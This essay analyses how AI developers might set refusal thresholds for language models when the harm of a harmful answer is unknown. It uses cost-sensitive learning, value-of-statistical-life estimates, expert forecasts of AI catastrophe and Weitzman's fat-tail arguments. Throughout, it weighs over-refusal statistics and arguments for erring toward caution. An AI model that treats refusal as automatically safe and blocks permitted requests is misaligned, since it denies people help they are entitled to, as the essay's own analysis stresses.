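# Erring toward caution when the true cost of a safety violation is unknown

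## The decision and its missing number

Erring toward caution means accepting more minor mistakes to make fewer serious ones. Engineers do this when they build a bridge stronger than its expected traffic requires. Drug regulators do it when they keep a promising medicine off the market until another trial has finished. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it when they train a model to refuse requests that are probably innocent. All of them give up some usefulness to reduce the chance of a safety violation, such as a collapse, a poisoning or help given to an attacker. How much to give up depends on how bad the violation would be, and usually nobody has a good estimate of that.

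Most of the difficulty appears in a single small decision. A language model receives a request that has probability p of being harmful, and it must answer or refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. The probability p is then the share of those users who would do damage with the answer.

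### Two errors and a threshold

The model can err by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) or by answering a request it should have refused (harmful compliance). An over-refusal deprives the person asking of whatever the answer was worth. If one over-refusal has a penalty of 1, one harmful answer has a penalty of w, the penalty weight, which is the number of over-refusals that would be equally bad.

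| | Request is harmless | Request is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers | 0 | w |
| Model refuses | 1 | 0 |

Refusing costs something only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Answering costs something only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × w. Refusal is the cheaper choice when pw is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

**refuse when p > 1/(1 + w)**

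The right-hand side is the threshold. If both errors were equally bad (w = 1), the model should refuse only requests that are more likely harmful than not. At w = 99 the threshold drops to 1%, and at w = 999 to 0.1%. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 senders mean harm. Refusing everyone gives a total loss of 995. Answering everyone gives a loss of 5 × 99 = 495 at the lower weight and 5 × 999 = 4,995 at the higher, so the model should answer if w is 99 and refuse if w is 999. For large w the threshold is approximately 1/w, so a tenfold error in the weight causes about a tenfold error in the threshold.

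The same reasoning applies outside AI. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the general rule for any classifier whose mistakes have unequal costs. Under this rule, the best action can be the one suited to the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also showed that when there are two actions and two true states, the costs affect the decision through only one number. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, write the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs, and note that multiplying both costs by the same factor leaves the rule unchanged. The cost of an over-refusal can therefore be set to 1 without loss of generality.

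The 1 and the w both measure how much worse the wrong action is than the right one for the same request. Elkan shows what happens when people forget this, using a published dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table charged 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one. But a bank has the same money after turning away either customer, so the two refusal entries should be equal. The threshold is one in six either way, but the total is wrong because the table counts a missed profit as a payment. The language model's table has the same form, so it is reliable for comparing ways of handling the same requests but not for adding up gains and losses across different ones. Because w measures a difference, it includes only the damage that a refusal would have prevented, which may be a small part of all the damage an attacker does if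 a search engine turns up the same instructions.

### Why better data on p does not supply w

A bank can calculate its penalty weight from its financial records. In Elkan's illustration, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. The weight changes with the payment, but the bank can always calculate it. No one has comparable records for harmful answers from a language model. The damage depends on what the person does next and may never be discovered, and the worst cases that developers worry about have no past losses to average.

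p and w are separate unknowns, so evidence about p does not reduce uncertainty about w. A developer might study a million past requests and learn that messages of a certain kind are harmful exactly 0.5% of the time, but still not know whether to refuse them, because 0.5% is below the threshold for w = 99 and above the threshold for w = 999. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan (2001) announced a paper with B. Zadrozny on problems where costs and probabilities are both unknown, which they approached by building an estimator for each. However, a cost estimator has to learn from past cases with recorded costs.

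Medicine has the same gap. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, used data on 740 men whose blood tests had led doctors to recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer. The data included the test results and whether the biopsy found cancer, which it did in 192 men. This is enough to compute a test's accuracy, but deciding who should have a biopsy also requires the harm of a missed cancer relative to that of an unnecessary biopsy, which the data don't include.

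Vickers and colleagues avoid this problem by inferring the weight from the risk at which a man would accept a biopsy. A man who would accept one at a 20% risk of cancer, but not at a lower risk, implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy, because a threshold t implies a weight of (1 − t)/t. They guessed that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, which corresponds to weights from 9 down to 1.5. Across that range, using their statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than a biopsy for everyone or a biopsy for no one. When one option is best at every plausible weight, it can be chosen without knowing the exact weight, though it helped a great deal here that the range was narrow.

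The same backward reading of *Claude's Constitution* produces a wide range of weights. Anthropic writes that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only 1 user in 1,000, or 1 in a million, could use them to hurt others. Those figures imply weights of at least 999 and 999,999. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high, which implies a weight below 1. Anthropic lists the probability of harm and its severity as separate considerations and mostly leaves the weighing to the model's judgment. It also tells the model never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, which implies that the 1 in the table should not be 0.

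### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the requests a system rates at 2% turn out to be harmful. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, because a forecaster who gives every case the same average figure is perfectly calibrated but no help. If one request in 500 is harmful, a system could rate everything at 0.2% and be right on average. Its developer would then answer every request at w = 99 and refuse every request at w = 999, where the threshold is 0.1%. Flores and colleagues add that, for a single known cost ratio, the probabilities need to be right only around the threshold. That is still hard to check at a threshold of 0.1%, since telling a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes thousands of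 labelled requests.

A threshold is calibrated when it matches the real costs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this for testing models on factual questions. The examiner tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, which gives the threshold rule with w = 9, under which the model abstains when the chance of error is above 10%. They use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model's choices following the stated target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method that lets a model adapt to the target in its prompt. An earlier method had failed to produce distinct behavior at different targets.

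Somebody still has to choose the target, and a model can faithfully follow a bad one. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harms, but they consider it impractical to set because it would vary by problem, application and user group. They settle for explicit, if somewhat arbitrary, thresholds.

Moving a threshold is also different from improving discrimination, which is how well a system tells harmful cases from harmless ones wherever its threshold lies. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two in 13 language models. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. From signal detection theory they took two measures. With H as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F as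 the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z as the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

- discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F);
- the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse.

The average criterion was 0.302 with prompts urging refusal and 0.553 with prompts urging direct answers, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. Discrimination differed greatly between models but changed little with the prompt. The three proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the finding rests mainly on the open-weight models, which received 850.

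By their formulas, at a d′ of 2.4 (about the level they found), moving from the "answer" criterion to the "refuse" criterion raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. In a million requests, the stricter prompt then stops about 74 harmful answers and adds about 26,700 over-refusals, or roughly 360 for each harmful answer it stops. This ratio is the break-even weight, the value of w at which the two prompts are equally good. The stricter prompt is therefore the better choice if w is 999, but not if it is 99. A model with a d′ of 3 could refuse 89% of harmful requests while still refusing only 4% of harmless ones, which would be an improvement at any weight.

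Developers work on both the threshold and discrimination. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold so that the classifiers would block some requests it knew were likely benign. It also says it will keep refining them to distinguish misuse from legitimate work, which would improve discrimination if it succeeds.

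### What takes the place of the number

Several fields have long made this kind of decision without knowing w. Structural engineers use a safety factor, a fixed ratio between the strength of a part and the load they expect on it. In robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, the designer replaces w with an uncertainty set, a range of possible values, and looks for a design that works even at the worst of them. Supporters of the precautionary principle presume that where serious harm is plausible, lack of proof is no reason to delay protection. All three approaches still require judgment, because someone has to choose the ratio, the limits of the set, or which harms count as serious.

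Most of the available evidence on language models concerns discrimination and where thresholds sit, and little of it concerns w. Surveys and expert judgment address w directly, but they record the trade people say they would make. Benchmarks of over-refusal count refusals of harmless requests, many of them written to look dangerous. Because researchers pick the requests, the counts are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user meets a refusal. Training experiments are more useful here if they measure both errors before and after a change, because nobody needs to know w to approve a change that reduces over-refusal without increasing harmful compliance. Systems in public use involve real users and real stakes, but the companies hold most of the figures, and attacks that a safeguard prevented are hard to count. A reader can sometimes work out from a company policy or a law what weight its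 writers were prepared to act on, as with the man who wanted a biopsy at 20%, but this doesn't show whether they had good grounds for that weight.

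## Attempts to estimate the cost by survey and expert judgement

How well the penalty weight can be estimated depends on the harm. Governments have put a price on preventing deaths for decades, and most of their figures agree to within a factor of two or three. Estimates are much worse for harms that have never happened, because estimators must first guess how likely those harms are and how many people they would kill.

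### Pricing a small risk of death

Economists define the value of a statistical life (VSL) as the total that a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer death. It is not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. *A two-stage random-effects estimator* (Newbold, Dockins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the VSL.

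Some researchers estimate the value people place on avoiding a death by comparing wages. If workers in otherwise similar jobs earn $800 a year more for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they are accepting $8 million per expected death. Other researchers look at what people pay for safer cars and bike helmets. In stated-preference surveys, researchers ask people what they would pay for a lower risk, or have them choose between options with different prices and risks.

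The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast (2026). Research estimates are mostly lower. The largest collection, in the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, covers 277 studies from 49 countries. One of its chapters, *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, gives a mean of $7.2 million for the United States, with a 95% confidence interval of $5.4–8.9 million. Newbold and colleagues suggest about $8 million, with a range of $6–10 million.

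The estimate depends on the method. Across all countries, the OECD's average was $8.4 million when based on wages and $3.5 million when based on purchases. For surveys, it was $6.5 million when people chose between options and $4.2 million when they stated what they would pay. Presentation may matter too. Surveys that used a visual aid to explain the risk averaged $5.8 million and those without one averaged $3.9 million, though these were different surveys in different places. When researchers in China repeated a survey after 11 years, the value had risen 25-fold, which they thought income growth could explain.

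Publication bias raises a more serious doubt. If researchers and journals tend to leave out low or negative results, the published average will be too high. The OECD cites one analysis in which correcting for this bias cut the average from wage studies by 70–80%, and another in which it cut the average from surveys by 90%. The OECD made no correction itself because the methods are disputed and no official guidance recommends one.

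Setting that doubt aside, a twofold error in the weight only moves a refusal threshold from, say, 0.1% to 0.2%. That is small compared with the million-fold range of weights that Anthropic's guidance for Claude implies.

Even so, in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision", according to the new regulatory text quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, object that the agency still counted the costs to industry and spent only six lines on how uncertain those were. They expect this to produce rules that are too weak, because nobody can weigh deaths against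 costs in dollars when the deaths have no dollar value. I think the main practical argument for using a rough number is that leaving a cost out of a comparison amounts to setting it at zero.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The VSL converts deaths into money, but researchers must first estimate the number of deaths. For catastrophes caused by AI or engineered pathogens, there are too few past cases to base an estimate on, so researchers ask experts and experienced forecasters.

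*Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced a study in which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Axios published the experts' figures for one of the top risks in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), and their figures assuming efforts to reduce that risk in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, called LEAP, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's May and June 2026 round. An earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters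 about epidemics in 2028.

| Event | Who answered | Estimated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's dangerous capabilities lead within five years to over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or civilizational-scale intangible harm | 272 experts | 21.5% on the current course; 12% with mitigation |
| An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | LEAP panel | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
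| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | LEAP experts | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow; 10% if it is rapid |
| A human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people (annual risk) | 46 biology and biosecurity experts | 0.3%; 1.5% if language models reach certain capabilities |

These answers are hard to turn into an expected cost because a respondent who gives a probability for "either of these" doesn't say which of the two outcomes they had in mind. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, 142 times the $100 billion that also counts as a catastrophe in the first row. In the second row, 50 deaths come to $710 million, but $100 billion in damage counts equally.

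Wording also caused trouble in an early LEAP question, which asked what share of panelists would pick each of several scenarios as the best match for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The two can differ a lot, since someone certain that progress will be rapid might still expect only 60% of panelists to agree. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

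There is also little track record for deciding whose estimates to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either long-range figure.

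A laboratory trial gave forecasters a more direct test. It compared people using language models with people using only the internet on three core laboratory tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group to succeed, and 7% did. The median forecast of how much language models would help was 27%, and the actual figure was 5%. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity and virology. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028 only slightly. That may be reasonable, since the trial tested models from mid-2025, but it shows that their estimates of a catastrophe depended only weakly on the forecasts that could be checked.

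*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the cost in dollars. It considers AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize viruses as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Such AI might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

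However, this is the price of a capability for a year, while w is the price of one answer. Nobody knows how many harmful answers a year would carry the added risk. If 1,000 carried all of it, each would cost $100 million on average, and if a million did, each would cost $100,000. The cost is also heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events make up most of it. The report's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Even at 1.0% a year, there is a 90% chance that a decade passes without an epidemic, so people would be slow to correct a bad estimate from experience.

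### What a refusal costs the person refused

The 1 in the loss table also needs a value, and researchers can at least ask the people affected. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States. Each participant sent two innocent-sounding requests to each of four chatbots, imagining a harmless purpose for one request and a malicious purpose for the other. For example, a participant might ask how to make fire without matches, either for a camping trip or to destroy evidence. The participant then rated the chatbot's prewritten reply on 7-point scales.

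Full answers scored 5.5 for satisfaction on average. A flat refusal lowered this by 3.5 points, a refusal with an explanation by 2.7, and "partial compliance" by 1.4. Willingness to use the chatbot again fell by 3.0 points after a flat refusal and 1.2 after partial compliance. These averages include malicious purposes. Over-refusal concerns only the harmless ones, for which the coefficients in the paper's fuller model add up to a drop in satisfaction of 3.9 points for a flat refusal and 1.6 for partial compliance.

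The form of a refusal strongly affects how people feel about it, but it is less clear that partial compliance harms them less than a plain refusal. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete reply that does not mention holding anything back. A user who doesn't notice the omission may be satisfied but still lack the information, and has less reason to look for it elsewhere than someone who was plainly refused.

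The participants were also playing a part, so they lost nothing when the chatbot refused. A real user might lose a few seconds or a day's work, and could give the same rating in either case. The study did not ask what people would pay for the answer, which would have given a cost in dollars, as VSL surveys do. Satisfaction ratings also don't measure the harm from answering, because the people a harmful answer would hurt don't fill in the survey.

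### Break-even analysis

Regulators who cannot put a monetary value on a benefit sometimes calculate how large the avoided harm would have to be to justify the cost of the precaution. They then judge whether a harm of that size is plausible.

Sometimes the dispute over the VSL would not change the decision. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent, according to a statement quoted by Hubbell and Krupnick. Nearly all the benefit came from avoided deaths. If the agency valued a life at about $11.7 million, then on its most favorable figures the rule would still have broken even at about $150,000 per life. The lowest figure in the earlier reviews that Newbold and colleagues list is $200,000, which is still higher.

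Suppose a language model developer is considering a filter on biology questions that would wrongly refuse 10 million requests a year, and guesses that each refusal costs the user $20. The filter then costs $200 million a year. If AI adds $100 billion a year in expected harm, as in the bioterrorism estimate, the filter has to prevent 0.2% of that harm to break even. The 46 biology and biosecurity experts' answers imply less harm. Their estimate of the annual risk rose by 1.2 percentage points, which means 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people, the minimum in their question. At $14.2 million per death, that is $17 billion a year, and the filter would have to prevent 1.2% of it.

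A developer could reasonably believe that a filter does that much, unless attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. But a stricter filter that wrongly refused a billion requests would cost $20 billion. To justify that cost, it would have to remove 20% of the risk under the higher estimate, and under the lower estimate even removing all of the risk would not be enough. The milder filter therefore looks worthwhile under both estimates, but whether the stricter one is worthwhile depends on which estimate is right.

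In the same example, if the milder filter stops 1,000 harmful answers a year, it wrongly refuses 10,000 requests for each one, so it is worth using only if w is above 10,000. At $20 per refusal, an average harmful answer would have to cause at least $200,000 of damage that would not have happened otherwise. The bioterrorism figures imply a loss of about $12 trillion per epidemic, so an answer causes $200,000 of expected damage if it raises the chance of an epidemic by about 1 in 60 million. Specialists can argue about whether a particular kind of answer does that, but few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 6 million and 1 in 600 million, and the decision could depend on it.

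## Decision theory with an uncertain penalty weight

Surveys and expert forecasts can leave the penalty weight w uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but a developer still has to set a threshold. Decision theory offers several rules for setting it, which differ mainly in how much caution they add because of the uncertainty.

### The mean weight

Suppose a developer thinks that w is either 9 or 999, with even odds. Answering a request that has probability p of being harmful has an expected loss of either 9p or 999p, which averages 504p. This loss is proportional to w, so a developer who wants to minimize expected loss needs only the mean of w. A mean of 504 gives a threshold of 1/505, or about 0.2%.

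A developer asked for a best guess of w might give the median instead of the mean, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the median is 99, with a 90% chance that w is within a factor of ten of that in either direction. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 264 and the threshold is 0.38%, compared with 1% at the median. If the 90% range widens to a factor of 100 in either direction, the mean rises to about 5,000 and the threshold falls to 0.02%, though the median is still 99. Half of that mean comes from values of w above 250,000, which together have a probability of about 0.26%.

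So the mean penalty weight already includes a good deal of caution, and a developer who raises it further to allow for uncertainty counts that uncertainty twice. Doubling the mean of 504 to be safe gives 1,008, which is higher than either value the developer thought possible.

Risk aversion can justify marking up the penalty weight. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studies classifiers whose mistakes lead to liability claims. It chooses the classification threshold that minimizes conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. Its case study is AI-assisted mammography, where a litigated failure to diagnose breast cancer costs an average of close to $1 million and a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. Compared with the threshold that minimizes this tail risk, a threshold chosen for accuracy carried 77% more of it in screening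 and 297% more in diagnostic use. But accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, so much of the gap may come from ignoring the average cost of a missed cancer.

A company that a single lawsuit could bankrupt has a clear reason to care about its worst outcomes. A developer's reason to add a markup is less clear if the penalty weight w already measures harm to people. The markup would need a separate argument, for instance that one disaster with a million deaths is worse than a million separate deaths.

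The mean of w is also the right weight only when the uncertainty is about the harm. Suppose the developer knows that a harmful answer costs $999 but thinks that an over-refusal costs either $1 or $111, with even odds. The weight is again either 999 or 9, with a mean of 504, which would put the threshold for refusing at about 0.2%. But refusing a harmless request now costs $56 on average, so the correct threshold is 56/(56 + 999), or about 5.3%. The developer has to average the two costs separately before taking their ratio. When the cost of a refusal is uncertain, using the mean of w therefore leads to too many refusals.

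### Rules that need only a range

A developer may have no basis for even odds and know only that w lies between 9 and 999. One option is to minimize the worst-case expected loss. Refusing has an expected loss of 1 − p whatever w is, while answering has an expected loss of at most 999p, so the developer refuses when p is above 0.1%.

Another option is to minimize the largest possible regret. Regret is how much more the chosen action costs than the best action would have cost, given the true w. For p between 0.1% and 10%, where the best action depends on w:

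- refusing has its largest regret if w is 9, when it is (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p;
- answering has its largest regret if w is 999, when it is 999p − (1 − p) = 1,000p − 1.

The two maximum regrets are equal at p = 2/1,010, or about 0.2%, and above that point refusing has the smaller one. For any range from a to b, the same steps give a threshold of 2/(2 + a + b), which is the ordinary threshold at the midpoint (a + b)/2. Here the midpoint is 504, so minimax regret gives the same answer as assigning even odds to the two extremes.

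At p = 0.15%, the two rules disagree. Refusing saves 0.5 units if w is 999 and loses 0.985 if w is 9. The worst-case rule favors refusing because it uses only the upper end of the range, so its threshold would be the same if w were known to lie between 998 and 999.

Both rules depend heavily on the upper end of the range. If the developer raises it from 999 to 9,999, the worst-case threshold falls to 0.01% and the minimax-regret threshold to 0.02%. With the upper end at 999, lowering the bottom of the range from 9 to 1 moves the midpoint only from 504 to 500. Neither rule helps much if the developer cannot defend an upper limit, and choosing such limits is a large part of robust optimization.

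Minimax regret gives a different answer if the developer can treat identical cases differently. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) considers a planner choosing between two treatments whose average benefits are known only within bounds. If the planner can split the population, the worst-case rule still assigns everyone the same treatment, but minimax regret divides people between the two. Under the paper's formula and the numbers above, the developer would answer a share (1 − 10p)/(990p) of the requests, which is 19% at p = 0.5%. This reduces the maximum regret per request from 0.95 to 0.77, consistent with the general result in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) that maximum regret is larger when the planner must treat everyone the same way.

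Splitting works better for a hospital than for a chatbot. If each message had an independent 19% chance of being answered, someone who sent the same request ten times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. A developer could randomize by account instead, though a determined attacker might open several accounts.

Ranges of costs can also be used in training. *Learning with Cost Intervals* (2010) presents a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes directly, and trains it on an interval of costs. In experiments, it did significantly better than standard versions trained on the lowest, mean or highest cost. This result is consistent with the argument for the mean, which assumes that p is already known, whereas during training the assumed cost also affects how the classifier separates the cases.

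Developers face the same uncertainty about w when they compare models, even if they never state a weight. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that a forecaster does best by reporting honest probabilities. Flores and colleagues draw on a theorem that any such rule is a weighted combination of the losses at different cost ratios. Choosing a standard score therefore means choosing how much each penalty weight counts. Accuracy, for example, counts only w = 1.

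### Which mistake is cheaper

A common argument for caution is that overestimating w does less harm than underestimating it. To test this, suppose the true weight is 99, so the best threshold is 1%. A lax developer who sets it at 10% answers requests between 1% and 10% that should be refused, while a strict developer who sets it at 0.1% refuses requests between 0.1% and 1% that should be answered.

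The extra loss from handling one request wrongly is |1 − 100p|, the difference between 1 − p and 99p. Wrongly answering a request at p = 5% adds 4 units of loss compared with refusing it, and wrongly refusing one at p = 0.5% adds 0.5 units compared with answering it. Each of the lax developer's mistakes can add up to 9 units and each of the strict developer's at most 0.9, but the strict developer may make many more mistakes.

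The total extra cost is the integral of |1 − 100p| over the requests wrongly handled, weighted by how common each value of p is. If requests are spread evenly over p:

- lax: ∫(100p − 1) dp from 0.01 to 0.1 = 0.405;
- strict: ∫(1 − 100p) dp from 0.001 to 0.01 = 0.00405.

If requests are spread evenly across probabilities of harm, the lax mistake causes 100 times as much loss as the strict one. An even spread is unrealistic because it makes requests with a 90% chance of being harmful as common as those with a 1% chance. If the density of requests instead falls as 1/p², where p is the probability of harm, the loss is about 140 for the lax mistake and 670 for the strict one, in arbitrary units, so the strict mistake causes about 4.8 times as much loss.

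| How the density of requests changes with p | Requests between 0.1% and 1% for each request between 1% and 10% | Costlier mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.1 | Lax, by 100 times |
| Falls as 1/p | 1 | Lax, by 4.8 times |
| Falls as 1/p^1.5 | 3.2 | Equal |
| Falls as 1/p² | 10 | Strict, by 4.8 times |
| Falls as 1/p³ | 100 | Strict, by 100 times |

These curves are only illustrative, and real traffic may not follow any of them, but they show that the answer depends on how much of the traffic is nearly harmless. In this example, strictness becomes the worse mistake once lower-band requests are more than about three times as common as upper-band ones. That seems plausible for a chatbot used by the general public, where many people ask about poisons or break-ins out of curiosity or for a novel, but less likely for a service that mostly attracts people looking for attack tools. A developer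 could check by estimating p for a large sample of requests, which is laborious but doesn't require knowing w.

Small errors in the threshold matter much less than tenfold ones. With an even spread, setting the threshold at 2% instead of 1% adds a loss of 0.005, which is 1/81 of the loss added by setting it at 10%. Near the best threshold, the added loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove a related result for tail risk, where the penalty grows at least quadratically as the threshold moves away from its best value.

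A developer who hugely overestimates the penalty weight w will refuse almost everything and lose at most the whole value of the service, while one who hugely underestimates it could cause harm worth far more than the service. This is a better argument for leaning toward caution than the general claim about overestimates, but it depends on how likely very large values of w are.

### When the mean has no limit

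If very large values are likely enough, the penalty weight w has no finite mean. Suppose the chance that w exceeds any number x (from 1 upward) is 1/√x. The median is then 4. If the developer caps w at a million, the mean is about 2,000 and the threshold for refusing a request is a 0.05% chance of harm. With a cap of a trillion, the mean is about 2 million and the threshold is 0.00005%. Without a cap, the mean is infinite, and the developer should refuse every request that has any chance of being harmful.

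Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that some real decisions have this structure. In his "dismal theorem", an economist has to use a finite amount of data to estimate how widely future economic growth might vary. Even if growth follows a bell curve, the true spread might be larger than the data suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a distribution with fat tails, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly. People also value an extra unit of consumption more the poorer they are. In Weitzman's model, this value rises exponentially as outcomes get worse, while the probability of those outcomes falls only as a power, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income for a small reduction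 in the risk.

Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. He calls this willingness to pay a "VSL-like parameter" (λ), by analogy with the value of a statistical life, and measures it in multiples of current consumption. For a moderate level of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), his equations imply that society should give up a share λq/(1 + λq) of its consumption to remove a probability q of such a catastrophe. In Weitzman's own example, λ = 1,000 and q = 0.5%, which gives a share of 83%. With λ = 100 the share is 33%, and with λ = 10,000 it is 98%. He thinks one could at best hope to estimate λ to within a factor of ten, so removing the infinity still leaves a large number that depends on a bound nobody knows how to set.

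Weitzman also thought his result might remove the need to assume "ambiguity aversion", a dislike of unknown probabilities beyond the dislike of risk. Ordinary expected utility can already produce very strong caution when the probabilities of disaster are poorly known. As with the simple mean, a further markup could count the same uncertainty twice.

Nordhaus and Pindyck both replied. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that fat tails alone do not make the expected value of extra consumption infinite. In his simplified version, the coefficient of risk aversion must also exceed one plus the Pareto exponent, which is lower for fatter tails. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got 4.2 for all falls of more than about 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative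 value, he concluded that risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. At the exponent for the worst falls, a risk aversion of about 3.4 is enough, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports from the economics literature. The data also come from individual countries that could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, so they don't cover a global catastrophe, and Weitzman's argument is about what we can't learn from past data.

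Nordhaus's stronger point is that the dismal theorem describes the size of the expected loss but not how much a policy would change it. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to how much to spend on deflecting the others. For the same reason, w includes only the damage that a refusal would prevent.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to the assumption that extra consumption can be infinitely valuable. If its value has an upper limit, a fat tail no longer guarantees a stricter policy. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of future warming, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gave a 4.1% chance of at least 10°C, and the thin-tailed one gave 0.67%. Yet if the value of extra consumption stopped rising at any level of warming below nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justified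 more spending on prevention, because it made moderate warming more likely (a 36% chance of at least 2°C, compared with 23%).

Pindyck adds that society faces many possible catastrophes but has only one budget. If preventing each of 12 catastrophes seemed worth 10% of GDP on its own, preventing them all would cost 120% of GDP. An infinite expected loss doesn't help anyone decide how to divide the budget. Weitzman acknowledged a similar difficulty, asking how to compare the tail risks of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Refusing a request can also have tail risks if the person asking is working on a vaccine.

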